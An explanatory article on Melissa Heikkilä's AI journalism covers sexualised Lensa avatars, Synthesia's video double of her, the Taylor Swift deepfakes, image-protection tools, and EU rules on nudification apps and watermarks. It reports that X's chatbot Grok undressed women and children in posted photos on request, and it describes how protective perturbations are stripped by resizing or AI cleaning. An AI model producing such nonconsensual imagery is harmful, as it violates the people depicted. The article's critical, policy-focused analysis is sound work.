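# Melissa Heikkilä's reporting on deepfakes, nonconsensual imagery and AI in elections

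## Melissa Heikkilä's work and the AI likenesses made of her

Melissa Heikkilä is a journalist who writes about artificial intelligence. SXSW London's 2025 speaker page lists her as AI correspondent of the Financial Times and as Finnish Science Journalist of the Year for 2025. She previously worked at the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat, The Economist and Politico Europe. She joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022, according to an older SXSW London biography, and was its senior reporter for AI. She also wrote for The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter.

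Heikkilä covered AI regulation before she reported on deepfakes. On 14 April 2021, a week before the European Commission was due to publish its AI rules, her article *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* described a draft that Politico had obtained. The draft banned certain uses of "high-risk" AI and set fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's turnover. *EU plans ban on AI for mass surveillance, social credit scores*, in the Indian newspaper Telangana Today, credited Politico with reporting the leak first. The proposal later became the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

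At MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä twice let companies make AI likenesses of her and wrote about the results. In December 2022, a phone app generated a set of stylised portraits of her, many of them nude. In April 2024, a company made a talking video double of her.

### How software learns to make a likeness

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it seems to show something that did not really happen. For years, people usually made them with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes, another learns to distinguish them from real pictures, and each improves in response to the other. Newer systems mostly use diffusion models.

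A diffusion model learns from captioned pictures, which software collects from the web by the billion, a practice known as scraping. During training, developers add random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. Once trained, the model can gradually turn random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. The associations it learns between words and visual patterns depend on the training pictures. If the pictures that came with a certain word were mostly pornographic, the model will tend to produce pornography when that word appears in a prompt.

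To portray a particular person, the software also needs pictures of that person, though far fewer than it once did. The app Heikkilä tried in 2022 needed 10 to 20 photos, according to *Avatars Gone Wild*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Synthesia recorded her in a studio to make her video double. It later accepted a five-minute clip from a phone or webcam, as the host of TED's *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* explained, and its current instructions, in *Photo Avatars Content Moderation*, call for a single photo. One photo is enough because the model has already learned from many other people how heads turn and mouths move. The photo supplies only the details specific to that person's face, and the model predicts the rest. A public profile picture is therefore enough to attempt an avatar, though the predictions can be wrong, and Synthesia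 warns customers that the avatar may not match their appearance.

### Lensa, December 2022

Lensa is a photo-editing app from Prisma Labs. In November 2022 it added Magic Avatars, a paid feature that turned selfies into fantasy portraits. The feature used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released that August. People installed the app more than 13.5 million times after the launch.

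Heikkilä described the portraits Lensa made of her in *The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me* (MIT Technology Review, 12 December 2022). Of 100 portraits, 16 showed her topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. The app showed her male colleagues as astronauts, explorers and inventors. A white female colleague got a couple of nudes but far fewer sexualised images than Heikkilä, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got results similar to Heikkilä's. Heikkilä wrote that her Asian heritage seemed to be the only thing the model had picked up from her selfies. Many of the portraits were of generic Asian women in the style of anime or video games, and she could not recognise herself in them.

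Most of her explanation concerns the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion scraped images with accompanying text. That September, she had reported in MIT Technology Review that searching the data for words such as "Asian" returned almost nothing but pornography. She cites the researchers Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, who had found racist stereotypes, pornography and images of rape in a similar data set. She also quotes Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, who found that CLIP, the component that helps Stable Diffusion match pictures to words, associated women with sexual content and men with careers.

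When Heikkilä told the app that she was a man, the portraits improved. They showed her clothed and in neutral poses, and in several she wore the white coat of a chef or a doctor. Her article also mentions female nudes that appeared with the male setting on, but the newsletter she wrote the next day omits them. The setting probably made such images rarer without stopping them, though she gives no count.

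Heikkilä did not think the data excused the company. Prisma Labs told her that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders, and that neither it nor Stability AI could consciously have applied any bias, since the model had learned from unfiltered material made by people. Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, answered that someone has to choose the data and decide whether to correct for it. Heikkilä went further in the 13 December 2022 edition of The Algorithm for MIT Technology Review, writing that somebody had made a "conscious decision" about the scenarios and about which body parts to highlight. She inferred this from the pictures. She had not seen the prompts that Lensa sent to the model, and supposed only that the male setting "probably" used different ones. Her better evidence came from a Stability AI spokesperson, who said that the original model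 came with a safety filter that would have removed such images, and that Lensa did not appear to have used it. Stability AI had its own reasons for blaming Lensa, but leaving out a filter is more clearly a choice than inheriting a skewed data set.

The 30 portraits illustrate a bias but are too limited to measure it. They come from one woman's selfies and one app, and the comparison group is a handful of colleagues who submitted different photos. Measuring the bias would require running matched sets of photos from many people through the same settings and having others rate the results without knowing whose they were. *Avatars Gone Wild* mentions other reports of sexualised portraits made from ordinary selfies. These make it unlikely that her result was a fluke, but they don't give a rate either.

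Later scholarship supports what Heikkilä says about the model but complicates her account of the cause. *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (Miltner, 2024) reviews research on Stable Diffusion before turning to Lensa. It cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that the model produced racial, gendered and class stereotypes, often entangled with one another. This fits Heikkilä's impression that the model was responding to an Asian woman and not simply to a woman. Thiel found child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B data set in 2023. But Miltner also cites work by Luccioni and colleagues on how hard it is to trace a given bias to its root inside a diffusion model. The data set is therefore a good explanation of Heikkilä's portraits, but nobody has shown that it is the whole explanation. Miltner also notes that LAION had warned against using the data in finished commercial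 products, and that companies largely ignored the warning.

For her own study, Miltner read 135 English-language articles about Lensa, including MIT Technology Review's coverage. She argues that they named the harms of image generators but treated those harms as too difficult to solve. She calls this a "discourse of inevitability" and thinks it suits the companies. The criticism partly fits Heikkilä, who wrote that her results were "not surprising" and that nothing was stopping people from using the app to make nude images of women without their consent. But she also spent a good part of the article on decisions that people at the companies could have made differently. The clearest example of inevitability in the article comes from a Prisma Labs spokesperson, who blamed "the existing biases of humankind".

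### Synthesia, April 2024

Synthesia sells video avatars to businesses, mainly for training films and internal communication. A customer types a script and a lifelike avatar speaks it. In *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me*, published on 25 April, Heikkilä (2024) recounts how the company made an avatar of her before it released a new generation of the product.

The recording took place in a studio in East London. Heikkilä moved her head and then her eyes in a circle in front of a green screen so that the system could register her colouring and features. She said "All the boys ate a fish" to capture the mouth movements needed for vowels. The crew filmed her standing in silence. Then she read a script for an invented YouTuber in neutral, encouraging, annoyed and excited tones. In some takes she held a metal pin between her fingers to test how well the software worked with hands.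 Downstairs she recorded voice samples, including a statement that she consented to having her voice cloned and used on one specific account, which belonged to Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs.

Synthesia then used large language models to help the avatar react to the script, so that it looked cheerful at good news and serious at bad news, and diffusion models to generate the pixels. The company had spent the previous year recording about 1,000 actors to train the new system, so it needed only one session with Heikkilä.

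When the first video began to play, Heikkilä briefly mistook the avatar for herself. It reproduced her mixed accent, saying "robot" sometimes in a British way and sometimes in an American one. Her partner thought the voice sounded exactly like her at some moments and like a generic American at others. The avatar hesitated less than she does and delivered Hamlet's soliloquy flatly. When she directed it to be furious about the nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift, it sounded only peevish. It could appear only from the waist up, facing the camera. Heikkilä judged that it could fool people who did not know her well. Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, was more confident, telling her "we're 98% there".

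Heikkilä also tested Synthesia's controls. According to MIT Technology Review, the company made no avatar of anyone without explicit consent, kept a record of every video and put a watermark on each. Automatic filters checked every script and passed doubtful ones to human moderators, whose team had grown from four people to a tenth of the company's 300 staff. Entry-level customers could make only factual content. To express opinions, customers needed an enterprise contract and a custom avatar, and only accredited news organisations could cover current affairs. When Heikkilä tried to make her avatar read out news of EU sanctions against Iran, the system flagged the account at once, and Voica texted her: "You got me in trouble!" This single attempt shows that the filter worked on an easy case, since the script was openly political and Heikkilä was a guest who was not trying to hide anything.

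Heikkilä gives two sentences to an earlier case, in which less candid customers got past the rules Synthesia had at the time. In late 2022, analysts at Graphika, a company that studies influence campaigns, found two videos from a pro-Chinese propaganda network in which "Jason" and "Anna", avatars from Synthesia's public catalogue, presented the news for a made-up outlet called "Wolf News". Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* notes that Synthesia's website then ruled out political content and promised internal screening of everything before release. The videos were clumsy, and neither drew more than 300 views.

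The Guardian's *‘It’s not me, it’s just my face’* traced five models whose faces had appeared in propaganda, including videos that seemed to support Burkina Faso's military ruler. International Business Times's *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* reported that another performer, Dewhirst, had sold his likeness to the company and found it praising Nicolás Maduro's Venezuela in an American accent. He called for "cast iron safeguards" through his union, Equity.

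Since Heikkilä's visit, the company has tightened some of its rules and loosened others. A customer who submits a photo must now also record a live video, state consent and read out a passcode, and moderators check that the two faces match. Under the rules Diaz-Gomes sets out in *Disagreeable Content*, a Synthesia help page, customers no longer need press accreditation to make news and political content, but they do need an enterprise plan and an avatar of their own. This lets more customers make political content but keeps them from using the catalogue actors, whose faces the propagandists had used.

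The loosening is clearest in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0* (Voica, 1 April 2026). Voica writes that Synthesia made its early filters strict and now wants fewer false alarms. Custom avatars fall under "a more relaxed set of rules". Customers can also design a face with AI instead of recording their own. Voica concedes that, for these faces, the company relies more than before on other firms' image models to block likenesses of people who have not consented. There is no equivalent of the consent statement Heikkilä read aloud in the studio for these faces, which supposedly belong to nobody.

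### Consent, and whether "synthetic media" is a different thing

Both tests began with Heikkilä's agreement. She gave Lensa her own selfies and asked for portraits, but she had not agreed to be undressed, and the app had no step that let her refuse. Synthesia asked her permission in words and tied it to a named account. She wrote in her MIT Technology Review newsletter, *My deepfake shows how valuable our data is*, that the company also promised to delete the avatar afterwards. In the same newsletter, she quotes Carl Öhman of Uppsala University, who points out that such contracts assume the person and the company will both last for ever, although data changes hands when companies fail. The actors' situation falls somewhere between the two cases, because they had signed contracts and taken payment but a stranger wrote the script.

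In the studio, Synthesia's production lead told Heikkilä that the company preferred "synthetic media" to "deepfake". Voica said that "deepfake" had come to suggest something unethical, and that synthetic media was the "more benign, productive version". Heikkilä wondered whether the distinction was "fundamentally meaningless" if the end result was the same.

Voica's distinction matters to the person depicted. Heikkilä could choose whether to take part, unlike a woman whose photos someone has put through an undressing app. But Heikkilä is right that the distinction is meaningless to viewers, because it depends on how a video was made and what it is used for, and neither shows on the screen. Graphika's analysts, who study propaganda for a living, at first took the Wolf News readers for hired actors. The people whose faces were used had agreed to be avatars, but their agreement did not help anyone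 watching.

Heikkilä overstates the point when she writes that even perfect safeguards would leave "an internet where everything is fake". A company training film that openly uses an avatar as its presenter deceives nobody. Audiences need to know when they are watching an avatar, and requiring disclosure would be a more defensible standard than Synthesia's requirement of consent. Heikkilä's practical recommendations come close to this, since she asks the industry for stronger moderation and for watermarks that survive tampering. Both would protect viewers as well as the people whose faces are used.

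## The Taylor Swift deepfakes: image protection, bans and platform measures

In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter, and drew millions of views. X temporarily blocked searches for her name and promised changes to its moderation. The White House called the images alarming. According to 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*, faking a picture of Swift six years earlier took thousands of photos of her face, powerful hardware and a lot of patience. By 2024, free online tools were enough. According to *Big Tech May (Finally) Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously* (Williams, 2024), the viral images came from a user of Microsoft's image generator.

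Heikkilä responded with two pieces in MIT Technology Review. "Three ways we can fight deepfake porn", published at the end of that month, proposed watermarks, tools that protect photos from AI, and regulation. In the other, an open letter titled *Dear Taylor Swift, we’re sorry about those explicit deepfakes* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), she was much gloomier about the first two remedies. She told Swift that "there is no neat technical fix for this problem", because the existing fixes were experimental and few companies had adopted them. The industry had shown no will to change its products, so she wanted lawmakers to force it to, and she asked Swift to press them. Heikkilä was thinking of people who, unlike Swift, could not afford lawyers, among them low-income women, women fleeing abusive partners, and children.

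### What the protective shields do

Heikkilä used the term "protective shields" for tools that invisibly change a photo so that AI systems misread it or produce a spoiled image when they edit it. The tools exploit a weakness in how neural networks process images. An AI system turns a photo into a list of numbers representing its content, and small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can change those numbers greatly while the photo looks the same to a person. The three tools she described act at different moments.

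PhotoGuard, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disrupts AI edits to a photo. An AI editor first compresses the picture into numbers, then alters them to suit a written instruction and expands the result into a new picture. PhotoGuard distorts the compressed version so that it no longer resembles the person, which makes the edit look unrealistic. Of the three, it comes closest to addressing nudification tools, which use AI to turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes.

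Fawkes, a tool from the University of Chicago, works against face recognition. If a recognition system is trained on a woman's Fawkes-treated photos, it learns the wrong features and may later fail to match her to an untreated photo. This could stop a stranger from finding out her name, but it does not stop a classmate who already knows who she is from turning her picture into a fake nude.

Nightshade, also from Chicago, acts even earlier, when a developer trains a new model. Its makers built it for artists whose work AI companies scrape without permission. A treated picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but a model processes it as something else, such as a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures will start to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

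Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Heikkilä that everyone should use Nightshade on every image they post. This is poor advice for preventing a deepfake of one particular person. Nightshade is meant to disrupt a model's training, but someone who uploads a woman's photo to a nudification tool is using a model that has already been trained. Nightshade might disturb the edit by accident, but PhotoGuard is the tool designed to do that. A private person's few dozen pictures would also have little effect on a model that learns from billions.

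The advice might help in one case, when someone makes a deepfake by further training an existing model on a small set of photos of the target. Treated photos could interfere somewhat with that training, but the attacker can choose which photos to use and needs only a few untreated ones posted by friends, employers or newspapers.

Luccioni's advice makes more sense as a collective measure. If millions of people protected their photos this way, scraping would become riskier, and companies might have to ask permission. That would be useful, but it would do little for someone whose classmates already have a deepfake app.

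None of the three shields would have helped Swift. Microsoft's generator makes pictures from written prompts, so PhotoGuard had no uploaded photo to spoil. The model had already learned what she looked like, and photographers and fans, not Swift, control most of the pictures it could have learned from. Heikkilä recognized part of this problem, noting that shields do nothing for photos already online and are harder to apply to celebrities. She also warned that later models might overcome them. Henry Ajder, a synthetic media specialist she relies on throughout her deepfake coverage, thought the shields would be most useful if social networks and dating apps applied them by default.

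Her warning has held up. In tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly weakened or removed such protections, sometimes just by compressing or resizing the picture and sometimes by using another AI model to clean it. Protections tuned to one model also tended to work less well on others. The defender is at a lasting disadvantage because an attacker can save a photo and wait for software that defeats the protection it was posted with.

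### The laws, and who can enforce them

For her third remedy, Heikkilä surveyed the law as it stood in January 2024. The United States had a patchwork of state laws and some bills in Congress, including one to make sharing fake nudes a federal crime. The UK's Online Safety Act had made it an offence to share sexual deepfakes but not to make them. In the EU, the AI Act would require disclosure of deepfakes, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, was meant to speed up the removal of illegal content. She thought China's rules went furthest, since they required consent from the person shown, identity checks on users, and labels.

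Ajder supported such laws but doubted they would be easy to enforce. A victim has to find out who made the images before she can build a case, and that person may be anonymous or live in another country. A criminal offence may still deter people who know their victims and could be caught, such as former partners and schoolmates, but it is a much weaker deterrent to strangers using throwaway accounts.

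In an August 2024 newsletter, Heikkilä wrongly wrote that the UK had banned the creation of sexual deepfakes as well as their distribution. The government of the day had announced a creation offence in April, but its bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Parliament did not enact the offence until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. She probably mistook the announcement for a law. The announcement alone had some effect, as a leading site for sexual deepfakes blocked British visitors that spring.

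US federal law has also changed since then. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it in July 2024, shortly before Heikkilä's newsletter, and again in January 2026, but each time it still had to pass the House of Representatives.

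The UK now has a 48-hour rule too, but the EU has no fixed deadline, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored*. They studied sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament and concluded that EU law acts too late and leaves victims to find and report the images themselves. A deadline solves only part of this, because it starts when someone complains, and the most-viewed Swift post reached its audience in less than a day.

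In the late-February 2024 edition of The Algorithm, Heikkilä reported a different objection to relying on bans. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, argued that a ban on deepfakes would fail against open models, which anyone can download and run on a private computer. Companies can't see the prompts people use there, and authorities can't recall the downloaded copies. Leufer wanted rules for everyone involved, from the developers of the models to the services that spread the deepfakes.

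The argument is strong against a ban aimed only at the people who make deepfakes, but weaker against bans in general, because most users never run a model themselves. They go to a website or an app, which needs a host, a way to attract visitors and usually a way to take payment. A regulator can find the businesses that provide these services, or those businesses can at least refuse to deal with the site or app.

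### Google Search, app stores and payment firms

Google made its own changes in the summer of 2024. Higham (2024), in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, explains that when a person gets a fake explicit image of herself removed from search results, Google looks for duplicates and tries to filter explicit results from similar searches about her. It also lowers the ranking of sites with many such removals. If someone searches for deepfakes of a named person, Google tries to show news articles instead. Higham reports that the year's updates cut exposure to explicit image results on such searches by more than 70 percent.

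That figure is Google's own, and it covers only image results for one type of search. Soon after the announcement, Williams found that the changes seemed to work for stars such as Swift and Scarlett Johansson, but deepfake videos of less famous influencers still appeared within the first three pages of results. This was a spot check, but it supports Heikkilä's worry that famous victims get help that others don't. Google's changes mattered because a 2023 analysis that Williams cites had found that Google was the largest single source of traffic to deepfake pornography sites.

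Williams also cites former Google employees who said managers had repeatedly refused to use StopNCII. This system lets a victim create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on her own device, and participating platforms then block uploads that match. Google announced in September 2025 that it would start using StopNCII. The system works well for blocking reposts of a known image, but it cannot catch a deepfake the victim has never seen.

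Heikkilä welcomed Google's changes in her August newsletter, and Ajder told her that people would now have to work harder to find the material. He also asked why Google did not remove the sites from its results altogether, as it does with child abuse sites. Heikkilä conceded that her January article should have said more about what companies could do. She wrote that app stores still offered apps that made nude deepfakes, and that payment firms still helped those apps earn money.

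The correction improves her original argument considerably. In January she had listed two experimental technologies alongside regulation and largely passed over the firms that make this abuse easy and profitable. An app store can remove a nudification tool for all its customers at once, whereas shields require every woman to treat every photo before she posts it. Removal won't stop a determined person with an open model, but it would deter many people who use these tools because they are easy to get.

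In May 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that deepfake porn apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times worldwide. The figure suggests that these tools circulate beyond obscure parts of the web, although it does not measure the number of victims, and one person may install several apps.

Watermarks, the remaining remedy from January, do little for the person in the picture, because viewers who know a nude is fake have still seen it. In July 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled on two sexual deepfakes of public figures and ordered Meta to remove them. Williams reports that the board rejected labelling as an alternative because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the images, and not only from their being misled.

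### Grok and the EU's ban on nudification tools

404 Media's reporters predicted in January 2024 that such images would not stop "until something far worse happens". In a worse case on the same platform two years later, users of X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos that other people had posted, and Grok published the results in the replies. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes countless sexual deepfakes, some of them of children. Euronews puts the number in the millions.

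The Grok case differs from the problem that Leufer's argument suggests. One company's products made and distributed the images, and that company could have prevented both. Users did not have to download an open model or remove its safeguards.

The scandal strengthened a proposal already under way in Brussels. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw a gap in EU law, which had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. On 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed on a ban to close that gap, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the deal to the outrage over Grok. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

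The new clause prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The only exception is when that person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

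For a provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, the ban applies in two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The second situation matters for general chatbots such as Grok. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider can therefore comply even if someone occasionally gets past its filters, as long as it responds to the failures it learns about. The standard is sensible because no filter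 is perfect, but it leaves companies and regulators a lot of room to disagree. The Commission's guidelines on it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

A deployer, someone who uses an AI system professionally, breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. A teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo is not a deployer, so punishing him is left to national criminal law.

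The ban also does not cover realistic pictures of a partly nude person if no intimate parts show and there is no explicit activity. Many of the Grok images humiliated women by putting them in bikinis without their consent, but a system that made only such pictures would fall outside the ban.

Lawmakers took up part of Leufer's point about open models. Under the regulation, what a developer must do to correct misuse depends on how it released the model, for example as open source. Köver explains that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This avoids blaming the original developer for everything strangers do with the model, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned would stifle open research. It also gives authorities someone to pursue when a business builds a nudification site on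 an open model. Leufer was right about copies already on private computers, which the rule does not affect.

### The first days of the ban

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification business with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €350,000. The maximum for large companies is a serious threat to one the size of X's owner, but a small operator who expects to disappear and reopen under another name may treat the fine as a business expense.

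Enforcement is similarly divided. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems embedded in the largest platforms, including a chatbot built into X. Most stand-alone nudification sites fall to national authorities, and some countries have none. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in a letter that three member states still lacked a basis for enforcing it. The three were Austria, Belgium and Croatia, according to a press release from the Green politicians who started the letter (Grüne, 2026). Their deadline for appointing an authority had passed on 2 August 2025. The signatories wanted the Commission to investigate from the first day without waiting for complaints, and to open proceedings against the states that were late.

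An early test suggests that their concern was justified. Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites from at least two EU countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to all ten sites. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her completely for free. The only safeguard they found was a box for users to tick to confirm that they had consent.

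The test harmed nobody because the woman did not exist, but the sites could not have known that. For a system made for nude images, the regulation calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and a box ticked by the user falls far short of that. Synthesia's live video and spoken passcode show that a company can do much better.

Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research and have an interest in showing that enforcement is weak, but others can easily check the finding. The sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One site, under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. A result from the first day cannot show whether the ban will work in a year, but it does show that the operators did not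 fear the ban enough to leave before it took effect.

On the first day, the European Commission did send requests for information to companies that lead people to these tools: Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to keep people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. It used the Digital Services Act because the new ban applies to providers and deployers, not to the stores that list their apps. A request for information is a mild step and may lead nowhere, but it is directed at the companies Heikkilä said in August 2024 that she should have written more about.

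The Commission's list omits the payment firms she mentioned alongside the app stores. Shultz and colleagues want payment firms, app stores, web hosts and domain registrars to have a legal duty to check whom they serve. For the small sites, this may matter more than the fines, because an operator can ignore a letter from a foreign regulator but cannot easily run a paid service without a way to collect payments.

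## Labels and watermarks: industry promises and the EU AI Act

Within weeks of the Swift deepfakes, several large technology companies promised to make AI-generated content easier to recognise. Heikkilä welcomed their plans in *Why Big Tech's watermarking plans are some welcome good news*, the 13 February 2024 edition of MIT Technology Review's newsletter The Algorithm. Meta had said a week earlier that it would label AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Images from its own AI tools would carry a visible marker, an invisible watermark and metadata. Google joined the steering committee of C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a file came from, and said it would put its SynthID watermark in every image from its new Gemini tools. OpenAI promised provenance metadata and a visible label for images from ChatGPT and its image generator DALL-E 3.

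Heikkilä called the announcements "extremely welcome" and much better than the status quo, "which is next to nothing". She still distrusted voluntary promises, because nobody holds companies to them and companies can change them whenever they want. She was hopeful because binding rules, including the AI Act, were on their way.

### Three ways to mark a picture

A visible label is a word or icon printed on the picture or displayed next to it by a platform. People can read it without software, but they have to notice it, and whoever posts the picture has to leave it there.

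Provenance metadata is a signed record inside the file. Under the C2PA standard, the software that makes a picture writes down which tool made it and whether AI was involved. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check who issued the record and whether the picture has changed since. Cameras can sign genuine photos in the same way. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but it doesn't stop people from deleting it, and a file whose record has been deleted looks like one that never had a record.

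SynthID hides a watermark in the picture itself. Google DeepMind first released it in August 2023 as a test version for a limited number of customers (Gowal and Kohli, 2023, *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*). According to Help Net Security's *Google launches tool to identify AI-generated images*, it consists of two AI models. One changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and the other looks for those changes and reports one of three levels of confidence that the picture came from Google's generator. A negative result does not show that a picture is genuine, since another company's generator may have made it.

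Everyday handling affects the three marks differently:

| Mark | Cropping | Taking a screenshot | Re-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Removes a label near the edge | Keeps a label printed on the picture, but can leave out one displayed beside it | Keeps a printed label, but a platform's own label stays behind on that platform |
| C2PA metadata | Often removes the record, unless the editing software supports C2PA and adds a new one | Removes the record, because a screenshot is a new file | Removes the record if the platform strips metadata from uploads |
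| SynthID watermark | Usually leaves it detectable | Usually leaves it detectable | Usually leaves it detectable, though heavy editing can destroy it |

Heikkilä saw "perhaps more hope" in invisible watermarks than in the other two, and she was right about pictures. Two weeks later, *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, came to a similar view. It rated labels meant for people as poor and machine-readable marks as fair, provided that good detection tools exist. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results, but their reasoning is sound. A hidden mark is harder to remove, but it is useless to a viewer whose software doesn't look for it.

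### Friction, and what a missing mark suggests

Heikkilä knew that people could get around all of these marks. She welcomed them anyway because Henry Ajder had told her the aim was to create a "perverse customer journey". Companies usually try to remove every obstacle between a customer and a product, but Ajder wanted to add obstacles for anyone making or sharing a harmful deepfake. Determined people will get past them, but others will give up, so no single obstacle has to be secure.

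The argument is good, but it supports some measures much better than others. A hidden watermark adds friction only if a platform checks for it and then blocks or labels the picture, because the watermark itself doesn't make a deepfake harder to create or send. Heikkilä also suggested in the newsletter that cloud companies and app stores could ban services for making nonconsensual nudes, which would create far more friction than any of the labels she welcomed.

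Heikkilä also reported an objection from Daniel Leufer, the Access Now analyst who doubted that bans on deepfakes would work. Leufer argued that if only the large companies mark their output, unmarked fakes become more believable.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 pictures, of which 800 are genuine and 200 are fake. If none are marked, each picture has a 20 percent chance of being fake. Now suppose the large companies' tools made 150 of the fakes and marked them all. That leaves 850 unmarked pictures, 50 of them fake, so an unmarked picture has about a 6 percent chance of being fake. The viewer now has more reason to trust the 50 unmarked fakes, even though they are no better made than before.

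So far the marks have done more good than harm, because the viewer can recognise 150 fakes that used to pass as real. But people who want to deceive will choose tools that leave no mark. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 pictures seem to show a politician taking a bribe, and ten are genuine and ten are fakes made with such tools. None of the 20 carries a mark, so each has a 50 percent chance of being fake. A viewer who has learned to expect 6 percent of unmarked pictures to be fake will badly underestimate the chance for these pictures, which matter most.

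Leufer's point is therefore a stronger argument against treating unmarked pictures as genuine than against marking fakes at all. Bart Willemsen, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly warns businesses in Entrepreneur India's *Watermarking AI Content* (2026) not to assume that a person made something because it has no mark. He adds that a mark doesn't prove the content is entirely AI-generated either, since someone may only have used AI to polish their own work.

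### What Article 50 requires

In her February newsletter, Heikkilä wrote that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act "require tech companies to disclose AI-generated content" and to take down harmful content faster. This is roughly right for the AI Act, but it combines two duties that fall on different people, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

Providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' methods, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that providers must also give people who come across the content a way to detect it.

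Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial by the time viewers first see it. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

Neither duty applies to a platform that only carries other people's deepfakes. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and help users recognise AI content, but the AI Act does not require this. Meta must now mark what its own generators produce. Its 2024 promise to label AI images on Facebook and Instagram goes further than Article 50 because it also covers images made with other companies' tools, although the Digital Services Act may impose separate duties.

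The Commission interprets "deep fake" broadly, to cover realistic content about people, objects, places or events that exist or plausibly could exist, if it would falsely appear authentic. The maker need not intend to deceive anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees, which is close to what Synthesia sells. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the consent of the person depicted does not affect whether content counts as a deep fake. This broad definition supports the doubt Heikkilä had in Synthesia's studio that "synthetic media" really differed from deepfakes.

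There are several exemptions:

- Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that do not substantially alter the original. The Commission also leaves out computer code, very short outputs and some internal industrial uses.
- Deployers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still have to disclose deepfakes, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.
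- Publishers need not label AI text if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.
- Authorities need not disclose uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.
- People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label anything.

The Commission's examples of the last exemption even include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. But someone who regularly makes money from such posts counts as a deployer, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

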